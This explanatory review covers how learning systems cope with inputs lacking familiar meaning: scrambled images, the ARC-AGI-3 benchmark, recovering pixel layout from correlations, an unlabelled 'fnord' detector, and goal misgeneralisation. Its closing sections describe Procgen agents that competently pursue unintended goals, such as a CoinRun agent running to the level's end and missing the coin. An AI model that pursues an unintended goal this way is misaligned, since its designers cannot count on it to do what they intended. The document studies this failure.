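Players' prior assumptions do more harm when acting on them ends the game. Dubey and colleagues built a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game before they could discover the rewards. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

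An agent without object semantics can't make this kind of mistake, because it has no expectations about princesses or ice cream for the swap to reverse. Dubey and colleagues never tested their agent on the swapped version, however. Lacking expectations only protects an agent from meanings acquired elsewhere. It can still learn a misleading regularity from its own training, like the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. It also needs millions of inputs to learn a game, even when objects are what they appear to be.

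In a later abstract, *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey and colleagues report that a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm learned a static game faster when it received only its own location than when it received the full image. This makes sense if nothing else in the image changes, because the agent then needs only its location, which is harder to extract from the full image.

People solved a game that hid everything except their own location much faster than one whose graphics prevented them from using their prior knowledge. They seem to keep trying to interpret a confusing picture, whereas an empty screen leaves them free to search.

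### Photographs that only a network can classify

A comparison using still pictures comes closer to Karpathy's guess that people would fail at scrambled Pong. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, distorted photographs from ten classes and asked 32 people and three convolutional networks to name the object. They trained each network separately on each kind of distortion. ResNet50, one of the three, had these accuracies on the full test set of 3,925 pictures:

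| Distortion | ResNet50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 100% |
| Half of the pixels moved | 83.9% | 100% |
| All pixels moved | 47.5% | 12.8% |
| Shuffled blocks of 80 by 80 pixels | 86.3% | 100% |
| Shuffled blocks of 20 by 20 pixels | 85.0% | 33.0% |
| Rows strung out into one long line per colour | 75.7% | 10.8% |

People scored close to the 10% expected from guessing on the fully shuffled and strung-out pictures. They scored perfectly when the pieces were large enough to recognise.

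Malik and colleagues do not describe the full shuffle as one fixed scramble. If they shuffled each picture afresh, all that remained was its mixture of colours, and the network's 47.5% shows how far colour alone can go. The last row of the table is a better match for Karpathy's case. Stringing out the rows moves the pixels in the same way in every picture, much as his code did when it turned the Pong screen into a list. (The networks had an extra input layer to read the long lines.)

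The human figures come from only three pictures per distortion, which is too few for a precise comparison. On those same three, ResNet50 recognised two of the undistorted photographs, while ResNet101, a larger network, recognised only one. The networks also learned each distortion from 9,469 pictures, while people had 11 practice pictures in total. The study therefore shows that a lifetime of seeing ordinary objects doesn't transfer to these pictures, but it doesn't show that people couldn't learn to read them with thousands of examples.

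### Games without familiar objects

The agent in the 2018 experiments started with no knowledge. Today's game-playing agents are often pretrained models that have already learned what a key is for. A benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is designed to make that knowledge useless. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small turn-based games, 110 of them private. Players start each game without being told the rules or the goal.

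The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Their names are withheld, in case a name gives away what to do. The designers also tried not to make the games resemble existing ones.

They kept four kinds of basic knowledge: that objects persist and can collide or hide one another; simple geometry, such as symmetry and inside versus outside; simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing; and that some objects pursue goals. Children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on an earlier competition. The closest of Dubey and colleagues' versions is the one with plain coloured blocks, where the objects no longer looked familiar but still stood out and behaved consistently.

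People see each frame as a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells. Models receive the same grid as text, in which each cell is an integer from 0 to 15, as ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies. Vertically adjacent cells are a whole row apart in the text, so a model has to work out which cells share a column. This does not seem to be the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, with the frame format unchanged, when it was given strategies that researchers had written with other games from the benchmark in mind.

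The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. If people typically finish a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$ on that level, up to a cap. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels have more weight in the total.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes frames to the model and actions to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

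| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at the March 2026 release | ARC Prize's official setup | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | ARC Prize's official setup | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | ARC Prize's official setup | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The July figures come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and, for Opus 5, from the news site The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores.

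Memory explains much of the difference between the harnesses. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The low early scores are therefore poor evidence that models can't understand a game without familiar objects, since some of the failures were due to lost memory.

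Astra now needs less experience of these games than people do. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turns unfamiliar games into short symbolic notes about positions, rules and planned moves. A learner can thus be efficient without recognising the objects, if it has other knowledge and reasons well. However, the action count excludes Astra's pretraining and its computation, which cost more than $17,000 for that run.

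Some of that knowledge may concern the benchmark itself. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's sudden improvement, and The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible factor. An earlier ARC benchmark, whose grids also consist of integers, provides firmer evidence. Its designers had removed every familiar symbol, but Gemini 3 Deep Think had still learned what the numbers stood for. It correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark.

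### When pretrained agents trust the picture

If pretrained models have learned what objects mean from human pictures and text, they might also make the same mistakes as people. *VideoGameBench* (2025), which tests vision-language models on commercial games, likens how these models play to how people rely on prior knowledge, citing Dubey and colleagues.

ARC Prize found signs of this when it examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models repeatedly mistook the abstract games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. The models chose actions based on these analogies and wasted moves on things that would only have worked in the other game, much as people did when they mistook spikes for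 ice cream.

The evidence comes from the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how they chose their moves. ARC Prize used other AI systems to search the records for patterns, then had a person check the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a separate run designed to elicit them. ARC-AGI-3 has no version with familiar pictures for comparison, so its scores can't measure how much semantics helps or hurts a model.

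Testing this requires two versions of the same game. *TextAtari* (2025) has language models play Atari games from written descriptions. For this test, it includes an "Obscured" condition that removes the familiar game terms, so the model has to reason from positions and numbers.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) contains the closest successor to Dubey and colleagues' experiment. Many reinforcement-learning agents store their past experience and train on it repeatedly. In the paper's system, a pretrained vision-language model scores the stored frames so that the agent trains more often on useful ones, such as those in which it picks up a key.

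The researchers changed only the frames that the vision-language model saw. In one version they swapped the objects' pictures, so that keys looked like lava and doors looked like boxes. In another they replaced every object with an abstract high-contrast pattern. With the normal pictures, the agent learned fastest and succeeded almost every time. Both changes slowed its learning and lowered its final success rate, and the abstract patterns also made the results vary most from run to run. The agent saw the original frames throughout, so the drop in performance came from the pretrained model's dependence on what the objects looked like.

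## Recovering layout and concepts from unlabelled inputs

A fixed scramble would probably defeat a human player, but it destroys no information, since anyone who knows the scramble can undo it. Writing down the scramble of the Pong agent's 6,400 inputs takes about 72,000 bits, or nine kilobytes. Someone who doesn't know the scramble can often work out the original arrangement from the scrambled frames, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

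### Rebuilding a row of five pixels

Suppose a camera has a single row of five pixels. Each pixel is black in half of the pictures and white in the other half, and adjacent pixels have the same colour in 90% of pictures. A fixed scramble hides their positions in the row, so we call them A to E in the order they arrive.

For pixels like these, the correlation is 1 if two pixels always match and 0 if they match only half the time, as unrelated pixels would. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. If the mismatches along the row are independent, each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.8 again, giving 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. Counting matches over many pictures produces this table:

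| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.64 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |

C and D have the weakest correlation, so they must be the two ends of the row. C's only correlation of 0.80 is with A, so A comes next. A's other neighbour is E, E's other neighbour is B, and B's is D, so the row is C A E B D.

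The order could equally be D B E A C. Reversing the row leaves every distance unchanged, so both orders predict the same table. More pictures would not help us choose between them. We would need some other fact, such as that the left side of the picture is usually brighter.

If the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, a two-dimensional picture recovered from these correlations may be rotated or mirrored. This does little harm when training a convolutional network, which learns equally well from mirrored frames and, if they are square, from frames turned on their side.

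### Rebuilding whole pictures

LeCun and Denker argued in 1992 that the right arrangement of an image's pixels might be too hard to learn from scratch. In 2007, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, tested this on photographs of objects, reduced to 27 by 27 pixels. They turned the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between pixels $i$ and $j$ into a distance,

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{-\log|\rho_{ij}|},$$

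which is short when the correlation is strong. The formula ignores the sign because two pixels on opposite sides of an edge can have opposite values and still be close together.

These distances are accurate only for pixels that are near each other. Le Roux and colleagues therefore used a method called Isomap, linking each pixel to its four nearest neighbours and measuring longer distances along the shortest chain of links. Isomap then finds the positions in a plane that best fit all the distances. Before measuring the error, the researchers rotated, mirrored and rescaled each reconstruction to match the original as closely as possible.

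| Images used | Typical error in a pixel's position |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.25 pixels |
| 50 | 2.43 pixels |
| 100 | 1.68 pixels |
| 1,000 | 1.21 pixels |
| 2,000 | 1.13 pixels |

Such a small number of images is enough partly because each one provides evidence about every pair of pixels, and a 400-pixel picture has 79,800 pairs. Small placement errors also matter little. The same method worked on blues music, where the "pixels" were the strengths of 30 frequency bands at 30 successive moments.

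The method needs pixels that vary. In MNIST, the pixels at the border are almost always blank, so they all look alike and the map folds in on itself. Le Roux and colleagues solved this by dropping the pixels that varied least. The same problem would arise in Pong wherever the ball and paddles never go, although a pixel that never changes also carries no information about the state of the game.

Le Roux and colleagues told their program to look for two dimensions. Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, showed that this number can also be inferred from the data. They scrambled black-and-white pictures of 50 by 50 pixels, made by piling up opaque discs, and placed the pixels with t-SNE, a method for mapping data that gives most weight to close neighbours. The fit improved from one dimension to two. With three or four dimensions, it depended heavily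 on one of the method's settings, which they take as a sign that two is right. They caution that this test may not work on data with many dimensions.

With only 157 pictures, the distances between pixels in the reconstruction had a correlation above 0.9 with the true distances. There were more than three million pairs of pixels, so most of the correlations measured from so few pictures must have been largely noise. But the strong correlations between close neighbours were reliable, and Rahman and Nemenman explain that a program can piece the whole picture together from these. A map learned from 40,000 of the disc pictures also restored photographs of landscapes, faces and animals scrambled in the same way.

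A designer could run a program like this first and then train a convolutional network on the restored pictures. The network would benefit from the layout even though nobody had specified it.

### A robot with unlabelled sensors

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, set a harder task, learning to control a robot without knowing what any of its sensors or motors do. Their simulated robot moved around a 6 by 4 metre room and sent the learning program 29 numbers ten times a second. A ring of distance sensors supplied 24 of them (one sensor was broken), a compass supplied four, and the battery supplied one.

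For five minutes, the program chose a new random motor command every second and recorded the sensor readings. It then compared each pair of sensors by the average difference between their simultaneous readings and by how often each gave readings of a given size. It linked sensors that were alike on both measures and grouped any connected by a chain of links. All 23 working distance sensors ended up in one group, and each of the other six sensors remained alone.

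The program next treated the average differences as distances and looked for positions that fitted them. The 23 sensors formed a ring, with a gap where the broken one was. In a second simulation, the method recovered the grid of a 5 by 5 camera that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast.

Once the program had the layout, it could detect when a pattern of readings moved around the ring and use this to work out what each motor command did. It found that the robot had two basic movements, turning and advancing, and used them to learn to follow walls.

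These results depended on a suitable world. Nothing moved except the robot, which stopped immediately when its motors did. The readings had no noise and changed smoothly almost everywhere, and the sensors were close enough together for neighbours to give similar values. Pierce and Kuipers also tried a room only half a metre wide. Sensors on opposite sides of the robot gave similar readings there because the robot was close to both long walls at once. The program failed to recover the ring and wrongly concluded that the robot had three basic movements. Correlations between sensors depend on the surroundings as well as on where the sensors are, and a learner that sees only one kind of place may confuse the two.

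Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later said in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* that the 1997 work had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem. By then they were working on physical robots.

### Local filters in fully connected networks

The programs described so far were written to search for a layout. A fully connected network is trained only to give the right answers, but its weights can also come to reflect the layout.

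Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained a fully connected network on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They removed the 30% of weights in each layer that were closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained again. After they had repeated this until 99% of the weights were gone, accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12%. (Guessing would give 0.1%, and the researchers deliberately kept the network simple.)

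In most first-layer units, the remaining weights connected to pixels that were close together. The units with the most connections responded to edges and patches of colour, much as convolutional filters do, and similar filters appeared at different places in the picture.

Pellegrini and Biroli's training meets the conditions of the equivariance proof, and their removal of the smallest weights does not depend on the order of the inputs either. The network would therefore be just as likely to develop these filters on scrambled pictures, with each filter connected to pixels that were neighbours before the scramble. So a training method that takes no account of layout can still produce a network whose weights depend on it.

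The result required a lot of data. As Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the number of pictures, the benefit of pruning shrank and the surviving connections came to look random. The local filters also faded when the classes became less meaningful. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) obtained local filters with a different training method, β-LASSO, which uses a modified penalty to drive many weights to zero. The paper reports that the resulting fully connected network came close to the accuracy of its convolutional counterpart.

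In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) obtained local filters without pruning or a special penalty. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of synthetic image, one with finer detail than the other. The network reached more than 98% accuracy, and about half of its units developed local filters. In larger tests, these filters together covered the whole image and resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

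To measure how concentrated a unit's weights are, they used the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2},$$

which is 1 when only one weight differs from zero and $1/n$ when $n$ weights are equal and the rest are zero. Reordering the pixels doesn't change it.

In their control experiment, they replaced the images with blurrier Gaussian ones that had exactly the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The network classified these almost as well, but every unit developed a wave-like pattern spread across the whole picture instead of a local filter. A program designed to recover the layout can do so from pairwise correlations alone, but this network developed local filters only when the images also had sharp edges, which are patterns involving more than two pixels at a time. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives how such higher-order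 patterns make a single unit's weights become local during training, and shows that the predictions extend to networks with many units.

### A built-in response to an unknown input

A learner can use the layout to tell which inputs belong together, but not what the designer wants it to detect. A designer who wants a robot to pick up rubbish can't write down what rubbish looks like if nobody knows in advance how the sensors the robot learns from encode their data.

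In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) ask how to build in a response to a concept under these conditions. They begin with a beaver raised in a house since infancy, which built a dam out of household objects although nobody had taught it to. A circuit specified by its genes to connect particular signals from the eye to particular movements would presumably fail if those signals arrived in a different order. It would also have been designed for branches and mud, which the house did not contain.

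Their experiment turns the problem into a reading task. The learner receives a sequence of two million images that spell out English Wikipedia without spaces or punctuation. Each image is a randomly chosen handwritten example of the right letter, in upper or lower case, from a collection called EMNIST. The same fixed scramble rearranges the pixels of every image. The learner gets no labels and isn't told which images show the same letter. Afterwards it has to respond whenever the images spell "fnord", a nonsense word from a series of novels in which people innately fear it.

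In a second version, photographs from CIFAR-100 stand for the letters. An apple means *a*, an aquarium fish means *b*, and a bus means *n*. The pixels are also scrambled, so the learner must discover which pictures belong together and which letter each group stands for.

If the learner could first sort the images into 26 correct piles, the remaining problem would be an ordinary substitution cipher. But sorting by appearance doesn't work, because a handwritten *a* is often closer, pixel by pixel, to an *o* than a *z* with a bar is to a *z* without one. When Pickett and colleagues sorted the EMNIST images with a standard clustering method and matched the piles to letters as favourably as possible, only 29.44% of the images were in the right pile.

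### How letter pairs identify the letters

The only knowledge the designer supplies is a table of English bigrams (pairs of consecutive letters), which gives how often each letter follows another. After a *t*, for example, the next letter is *h* about 14% of the time. The table stays fixed while a small fully connected network, the encoder, learns to fit the images to it.

For image $i$, the encoder outputs a probability $e_{i,x}$ for each letter $x$. The table turns these into a prediction for the next image,

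$$d_{i+1,y} = \sum_x e_{i,x}\,\mathrm{Bi}(y \mid x),$$

where $\mathrm{Bi}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ follows $x$. If the encoder is certain that an image shows a *t*, the prediction for the next one is 14% *h*, and so on through the alphabet.

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, measures how well this prediction picks out the image that really came next. Imagine drawing a letter $j$ from the prediction and then drawing an image from all those in the batch, in proportion to how strongly the encoder assigns each to $j$. The probability of drawing the right image is

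$$p_i = \sum_j d_{i,j}\,\frac{e_{i,j}}{\sum_k e_{k,j}}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_i \log p_i,$$

where $|B|$ is the number of images in the batch.

The denominator keeps the encoder from taking a shortcut. If it gave every image the same probabilities, each prediction would fit perfectly, but $p_i$ would be $1/|B|$, no better than picking an image at random. Now suppose the encoder recognises every letter and an *h* follows a *t*. Since *h* makes up 3.67% of the text, about $0.0367\,|B|$ images in the batch show an *h*, and

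$$p_i = \frac{0.14}{0.0367\,|B|} \approx \frac{3.8}{|B|},$$

nearly four times better than chance.

In the text, *l* is as common as *h*, so letter frequencies alone don't distinguish them, but the frequencies of letter pairs do. If the encoder swapped the two, it would often label the image after a *t* as *l*, which seldom follows *t*, and the loss would rise. In a large batch, no consistent relabelling of the letters can have a lower average loss than the correct one, because no predictions do better on average than the true probabilities.

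A detector written in advance then sums the log probabilities that five successive images show *f*, *n*, *o*, *r* and *d*. It responds when the total exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from the known share of trigger words in the test.

### What the encoder learned

Half of the 20,000 test sequences spelled "fnord", so guessing gives 50% accuracy for detection. For single letters, guessing gives 3.85%. The table compares the method with alternatives that use a simpler loss or only single-letter frequencies.

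| Method | "fnord", EMNIST | "fnord", CIFAR | Letters, EMNIST | Letters, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, loss described above | 99.88% | 85.49% | 82.14% | 23.80% |
| Letter pairs, simpler loss | 98.18% | 81.90% | 66.71% | 21.08% |
| Single letters, similar loss | 64.12% | 56.08% | 4.47% | 4.74% |
| Single letters, simpler loss | 69.08% | 47.47% | 4.39% | 3.82% |
| Same encoder trained with labels | – | – | 82.26% | 33.36% |

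The encoder recognised handwriting almost as well without labels as with them. It recognised fewer than a quarter of the photographs, but labels would have raised this only to a third, so much of the poor result is due to the network's small size. The detector can still work because it combines evidence from five pictures. In the best photograph run, the encoder eventually recognised *n*, *o*, *r* and *d* more than half the time, but not *f*.

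The method didn't depend on the particular word. Average accuracy across 2,000 other triggers, including random strings that never occurred in training, was 99.09% on EMNIST and 83.73% on CIFAR. Longer triggers were generally easier to detect.

Training was less reliable than these figures suggest, because a single run usually got stuck with a faulty assignment of letters. Pickett and colleagues therefore started 64 runs from different random weights and kept the one with the lowest loss, which needs no labels. This took three GPU-hours, which they consider far too much for such an easy set of images. The encoder tended to find common letters first, beginning with *e*. In the best run on photographs, it found *h* well before *o*, even though *o* is more than twice as common, probably because *h* often follows *t*.

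### What relations leave undetermined

In both the row of pixels and the stream of letters, the learner identifies each item by its relations to the others, so it can't choose between two labellings that give the same relations.

For letters, let $\pi$ be a relabelling that sends each letter to some other letter or to itself. If

$$\mathrm{Bi}(\pi(y) \mid \pi(x)) = \mathrm{Bi}(y \mid x)$$

for every pair of letters, then $\pi$ is a symmetry of the table. Take any encoder and relabel its outputs by $\pi$. Its predictions change in the same way, so the loss is exactly the same, and no amount of text will show which encoder is right.

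In a three-letter language that only repeats *abcabcabc*, relabelling *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a* leaves the table of letter-pair frequencies unchanged, and so does shifting the labels once more. If *c* sometimes occurs twice in a row, only the correct labelling fits the table. English has enough irregularities like this for pair frequencies to determine the letters. Single-letter frequencies alone can't distinguish two equally common letters.

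An agent that acts has more relations to learn from, since it can observe what each action does, but symmetries can remain. Pong is nearly the same game when it is turned upside down and the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. An agent with unlabelled pixels and actions can learn to win, but it can't learn which direction people call "up", which would matter if the designer had built in an instruction to stay near the top.

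### Whether networks converge on the same representations

Individual hidden units don't correspond from one training run to the next. The units of a hidden layer can swap places without affecting the output, as long as their weights move with them, so the Pong agent's 200 hidden units have 200! equivalent arrangements. This makes it harder to build in a response, because a detector wired to the 17th unit would pick up something different after each training run.

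Networks trained on the same data from different random weights may learn similar representations, apart from the order of their units. Pickett and colleagues cite 2022 work by Entezari and colleagues as some evidence for this, and the match that Ingrosso and Goldt found between fully connected and convolutional filters also suggests it. By the equivariance proof, giving each fully connected network its own scramble would not make the networks any less alike, once we allow for the scrambles.

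Finding similarities across different kinds of data would be more useful to a designer, who could then describe a concept in words and find its counterpart among a robot's sensor readings. In comparable work from 2018, which Pickett and colleagues discuss, Conneau and colleagues matched the words of two languages without translated examples by finding a linear map that aligned one language's word vectors with the other's. Their method relied on pretrained word vectors for a fixed vocabulary, whereas a camera can produce endlessly many different images.

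There is also evidence against expecting representations to converge. Ingrosso and Goldt's networks learned very different filters for sharp and blurred images, although the two sets of images had the same pairwise correlations and the networks reached almost the same accuracy on both. In the letter experiment, most runs ended with the wrong letters even though they used the same architecture, loss and text, so training may not reliably find a representation even when the data determine it.

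### From letters to rubbish

The letter experiment shows that a designer can specify a concept without knowing how the inputs will encode it, but the designer must still know a good deal else. Pickett and colleagues knew that there were 26 letters, that each image showed exactly one, and how often the trigger would appear in the test. Their table of pairs and the text the learner had to read both came from English Wikipedia. They did not test other kinds of English, where the frequencies would differ.

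The table would also become unmanageable for larger sets of concepts. For 30,000 words, it would have 900 million entries, and most pairs would be too rare to count accurately. Pickett and colleagues suggest replacing it with a language model, but their loss requires a model that accepts probabilities over words as input, instead of definite words.

Unlike the beaver, which built a dam, the detector recognises a word but doesn't act on it. Pickett and colleagues propose attaching a reward to the detector, so that a robot would learn to bring about what the detector recognises. The detector's mistakes would then affect what the robot learns, and the photograph version was wrong about one sequence in seven.

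Pickett and colleagues also consider a robot that mistakes a dog for rubbish and throws it away. They suspect that this would not happen if the robot had enough related concepts. If "rubbish" meant dogs, nothing suitable would be left for "leash", "wag" and "tail" to mean. The idea is plausible for dogs, which have many distinctive relations to other things, but the researchers acknowledge that it needs testing.

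The argument is weaker when two things have almost the same relations, like the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. If a designer described the ball only as something whose height shows where the agent's paddle should go, the opponent's paddle would fit the description nearly as well. The designer would have to add that the ball crosses the screen from side to side, which the paddle never does.

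Some concepts may not be definable by relations among sensor readings. A letter's place in English text is enough to identify it, but whether a paper cup is rubbish depends on whether its owner has finished with it. If two cups look the same and stand in the same place, the readings may contain no relation that tells them apart.

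## Does ignoring meaning make an agent less reliable?

When two things are interchangeable in training, the learner's inductive bias determines which of them the agent will act on. For the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle, it was the wrong one. It is tempting to blame such failures on the indifference that Karpathy described, since an agent that doesn't know what a ball is has no reason to favour it over a paddle. In steps, the argument is:

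1. The learner has no preference for patterns that make sense to people.
2. In training, several patterns predict the reward, and the designer intended only one of them.
3. In deployment, these patterns come apart.
4. So the agent may follow a pattern that the designer did not intend.

This reconstruction combines claims from separate papers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) come close to the first premise when they write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature", but they were writing about networks that label photographs, not about agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) cover the other steps, arguing that misleading patterns are common in complex environments and that the outcome depends mostly on whether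 the learner's inductive biases favour one of them.

### Two cues that training cannot tell apart

Part of the first premise can be proved. Suppose that in training, two adjacent pixels, $a$ and $b$, and two pixels far from each other, $c$ and $d$, are all white when the correct move is up and black when it is down. To a person, $a$ and $b$ would look like a small object, and $c$ and $d$ like two unrelated specks.

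Let $\tau$ be the scramble that swaps $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$. Assume that this swap leaves the data distribution unchanged, so a training set with the pairs swapped is exactly as probable as the original. To measure how much a trained network $f$ relies on the adjacent pair, blank out those two pixels and see how far the output moves on average:

$$R_{ab}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x) - f(x \text{ with } a \text{ and } b \text{ blank})\bigr|.$$

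$R_{cd}(f)$ measures reliance on the distant pair in the same way.

If the learner is permutation-equivariant, training on swapped examples produces the network $f(\tau(x))$ with the same probability as training on the originals produces $f(x)$. But swapped and original training sets are equally probable, so the two networks are equally probable results of ordinary training. The second network relies on the adjacent pair exactly as much as the first relies on the distant pair. Therefore

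$$P(R_{ab} > R_{cd}) = P(R_{cd} > R_{ab}).$$

The learner is equally likely to end up relying more on either pair, but it doesn't necessarily ignore the other. For example, a network with no hidden layer multiplies each of the four pixel values (1 for white, −1 for black) by its own weight and adds the results. It should output 1 for "up" and −1 for "down". Its random starting weights might be 0.2 and 0.1 for the adjacent pair and −0.1 and 0 for the distant pair.

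During training, the four pixels always have the same value, so every gradient step changes all four weights by the same amount. Training ends when the weights add up to 1, at 0.4 and 0.3 for the adjacent pair and 0.1 and 0.2 for the distant pair. The network uses both pairs, and blanking either one still leaves an output with the right sign. If the pairs later disagree, with $a$ and $b$ white and $c$ and $d$ black, the output is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which matches the sign of the adjacent pair. If the two pairs had started with each other's weights, which was just as likely, the output would be −0.4. Training doesn't change the difference between the pairs' total weights, so the random starting weights determine which pair the output follows.

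The assumption about the swap fails in most real pictures, because swapping the pairs would disturb their relations to the pixels around them. The symmetry also fails if one cue is stronger. If the distant pixels had values of 2 and −2, each step of plain gradient descent would change their weights twice as much, and each change would have twice the effect on the output, so the distant pair would gain influence four times as fast. A learner that ignores layout can therefore still strongly favor some cues or rules over others, such as bright cues over faint ones or simple rules over complicated ones.

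Convolution removes some of the indifference to layout. If the signal were whether the two pixels of a pair match, one small window could compare $a$ with $b$, but only a later layer could compare $c$ with $d$. So if indifference to layout caused agents to follow the wrong pattern, convolutional agents should be much less prone to doing so.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained convolutional agents on games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. Each agent normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The researchers then changed the levels to separate the intended goal from something that had accompanied it in training.

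| Game | Rewarded in training | What went with it | What the agent did after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The coin was always at the right-hand end | Ran to the end, often missing the coin |
| Maze | Reaching cheese | The cheese was always in the top right corner | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | The target was both yellow and a line | Usually chose a yellow gem over a red line |
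| Keys and Chests | Opening chests with keys | Keys were scarce, so each one was useful | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

These are cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent outside its training conditions competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the reward was not at fault.

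jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier account of the same project, suggest that the agent learned to go right because this is the simplest rule in terms of actions. A further test supports them. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

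The agent's network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the first. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. Although the two outputs used the same convolutional layers and the same experience, they learned different wrong cues, with the first learning to move right and the critic learning to value being at the wall.

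Moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A reader commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post estimated that it became about a third as common. The maze agent's behavior was harder to change. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner of the maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

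Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end did not ignore it completely. An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would miss an invisible one. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that. Like the four-pixel network, they may have relied on both cues, though far more on one.

Convolution did not prevent any of these failures. Its shared weights make it easier to detect a coin anywhere on the screen, but training did not require the agent to look for one. Because the researchers designed the levels to satisfy the second and third premises, the experiments provide little evidence of how often those premises hold elsewhere.

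### Colour against shape

In the maze with a yellow line, the agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way. The agent apparently relied more on colour than on shape. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and its training did not distinguish between the two goals.

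Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that part of the result came from low image resolution. The game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible. It also cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

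The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the researchers made the line green, many chose the line.

This happens because a screen makes yellow by combining red and green, which reach the network as two separate channels. An agent that finds the yellow line through the green channel will also respond to a green line. An agent that uses the red channel can't find the green line that way, so it goes to the yellow gem. The apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice between channels.

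On a plain black background, the yellow line is equally strong in both channels, so this is close to a test of the two-cue proof. The proof applies to red and green because swapping them makes no difference to a convolutional learner, and it implies that agents should be equally likely to prefer either channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave their agents a choice between a red line and a green line, the preferences split roughly evenly. Many agents had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. The symmetry was not perfect, and agents that preferred red also navigated somewhat worse, possibly because of the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

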